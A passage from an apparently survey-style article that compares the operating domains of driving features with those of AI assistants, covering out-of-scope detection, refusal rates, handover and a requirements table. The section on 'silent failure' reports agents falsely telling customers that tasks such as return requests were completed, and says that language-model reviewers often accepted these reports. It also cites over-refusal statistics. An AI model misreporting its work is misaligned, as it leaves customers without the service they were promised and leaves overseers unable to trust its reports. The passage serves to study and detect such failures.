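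*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial methods do not predict how factors interact. Software testers have checked whether conventional programs' failures involve only a few factors by raising *t* step by step and counting the failures. No study appears to have done this for a language model.

### Can an assistant recognise a request outside its domain?

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports error rates for a narrow task, sorting documents into sixteen categories. It tested four language models on 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the categories, so the correct response was always to reject. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37% and 64% of the documents, depending on the instructions. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3% and 20%, and assigned most of the others to one of the categories.

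Even the best result left more than a third of the documents undetected. If 5% of an assistant's 100,000 daily messages were outside its domain, a detector with that miss rate would let through about 1,800 a day. None of the four models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, which would probably do better. But the experiment included no permitted documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The result agrees with *OffTopicEval*, which found that models do not reliably stay within an assigned purpose.

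A separate program in front of the model may be more dependable. *SCOPE* (2026) proposes one that rejects unsuitable requests before the model starts to write. The developer chooses the share of permitted requests that the program may wrongly reject, for example 1%. Roughly, the program scores a sample of permitted requests by how unfamiliar they look and sets the rejection threshold so that only about 1% of them exceed it. This gives a statistical guarantee on the share of wrong rejections, as long as future permitted requests resemble the sample.

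The guarantee protects customers from needless rejections, but it doesn't limit how many forbidden requests get through. A developer has to measure that on examples of forbidden requests, and the result may not hold for kinds missing from the examples. For the dry-motorway feature, the equivalent would be a guarantee that the car rarely stops in dry weather, with no limit on how often it keeps driving in rain.

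*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) combines a small classifier with a language model. The classifier, already used in a service with tens of thousands of interactions a day, handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. This saves computation, but a forbidden request that the classifier confidently accepts never reaches the language model.

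### When is it safe to decline, hand over or stop?

Declining a request serves the same purpose as stopping a car if the user loses little by waiting, as with most refunds. But delay may harm someone who has taken a double dose of medicine, so a refusal alone would be more like stopping in a live traffic lane. The assistant should at least direct that person to emergency help.

An assistant that refuses too often is also of little use. *TRIDENT* (2025) gave models 2,000 safe questions in each of three fields: law, finance and medicine. General-purpose models refused fewer than 1% of them, and models built as safety filters refused fewer than 1.2%. These low rates are reassuring, but the questions came from existing test sets and lacked the personal disclosures that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found in real conversations.

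No study seems to have measured how often a handover from a language model to an employee succeeds. Such a study would need to record how long customers wait, whether the employee receives enough of the conversation, and whether the problem gets solved. It should also include a day when many customers need an employee at once.

The harm from stopping an agent mid-task depends partly on the order of the steps. Suppose an agent changes a passenger's flight by cancelling the old ticket and then buying a new one. If it stops between the two steps, the passenger has no seat. Reserving the new seat before cancelling the old one would be safer, because the passenger would have a seat wherever the agent stopped. Many tasks can be ordered this way, but the order has to be designed before the agent starts.

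An agent may also wrongly report that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines cases such as an agent that tells a customer it has submitted a return request when no return exists. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce completion. Such a report gives nobody a reason to step in, so no fallback begins, just as when a car leaves its ODD without detecting it.

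Language models that reviewed the agents' work often accepted these false reports. Simpler programs trained on features such as the sequence of the agent's actions found four to eight times as many false reports for the same amount of human checking. The programs were reliable within each benchmark, but that doesn't show they would work on a new service. Where possible, an operator should check the booking or the database directly, as AppWorld does.

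### Three cases compared

Versioning has received the least study. OpenAI gives its usage data a version number, and Anthropic lists the changes to its methods in each edition, but no study appears to examine whether companies that run narrow assistants do the same. In the table, "narrow assistant" means one like the airline's refund service, and "by design" marks a judgement based on that example rather than on a study.

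| Requirement | Motorway driving feature | Narrow assistant | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observers agree on each value | Partly met: rain and wind have units, but traffic density does not | Partly met: word counts and settings are exact by design, but language detection makes errors | Partly met: kappa is 0.82 for purpose, but only 0.46 between people for topics |
| 2. Classes are separate and exhaustive | Partly met: some of BSI's bands overlap, though this is easy to fix | Met by design: a menu gives each request one type | Not met: nearly all the "Expressing" conversations that a researcher read also contained a request |
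| 3. The system can tell whether it is inside its domain | Partly met: maps identify motorways, but Waymo's cars missed some construction zones | Partly met: four models missed 36% to 97% of documents outside their categories | Not met: with every request allowed, there is no boundary to check |
| 4. Attributes bear on failure, and cases in one cell turn out alike | Partly met: rain has mostly gradual effects, but a network can mistake street art for a bus | Partly met: Sorokin and colleagues' attributes predicted failures, but nobody has shown that cells are uniform | Not met: satisfaction varies by topic, but no study shows similar results within a topic |
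| 5. Joint frequencies are measurable and stable, and nobody sets them to cause failures | Partly met: records exist, but combinations are sparse and vary by season | Partly met: the operator can log every conversation by design, but strikes and attackers change the mix | Not met: multimedia's share more than tripled in a year, and the data exclude banned accounts |
| 6. A safe response exists outside the domain | Partly met: a hard shoulder is a reasonable place to stop, but a live lane is not | Partly met: refunds can wait, but no study has measured handover to employees | Partly met: declining works for questions that can wait, but not for half-finished tasks |
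| 7. Extensions have versions | Met: a developer can name the edition of ISO 34503 | Met by design: the operator controls its own list | Partly met: OpenAI numbers its data releases, but "Expressing" has two definitions |
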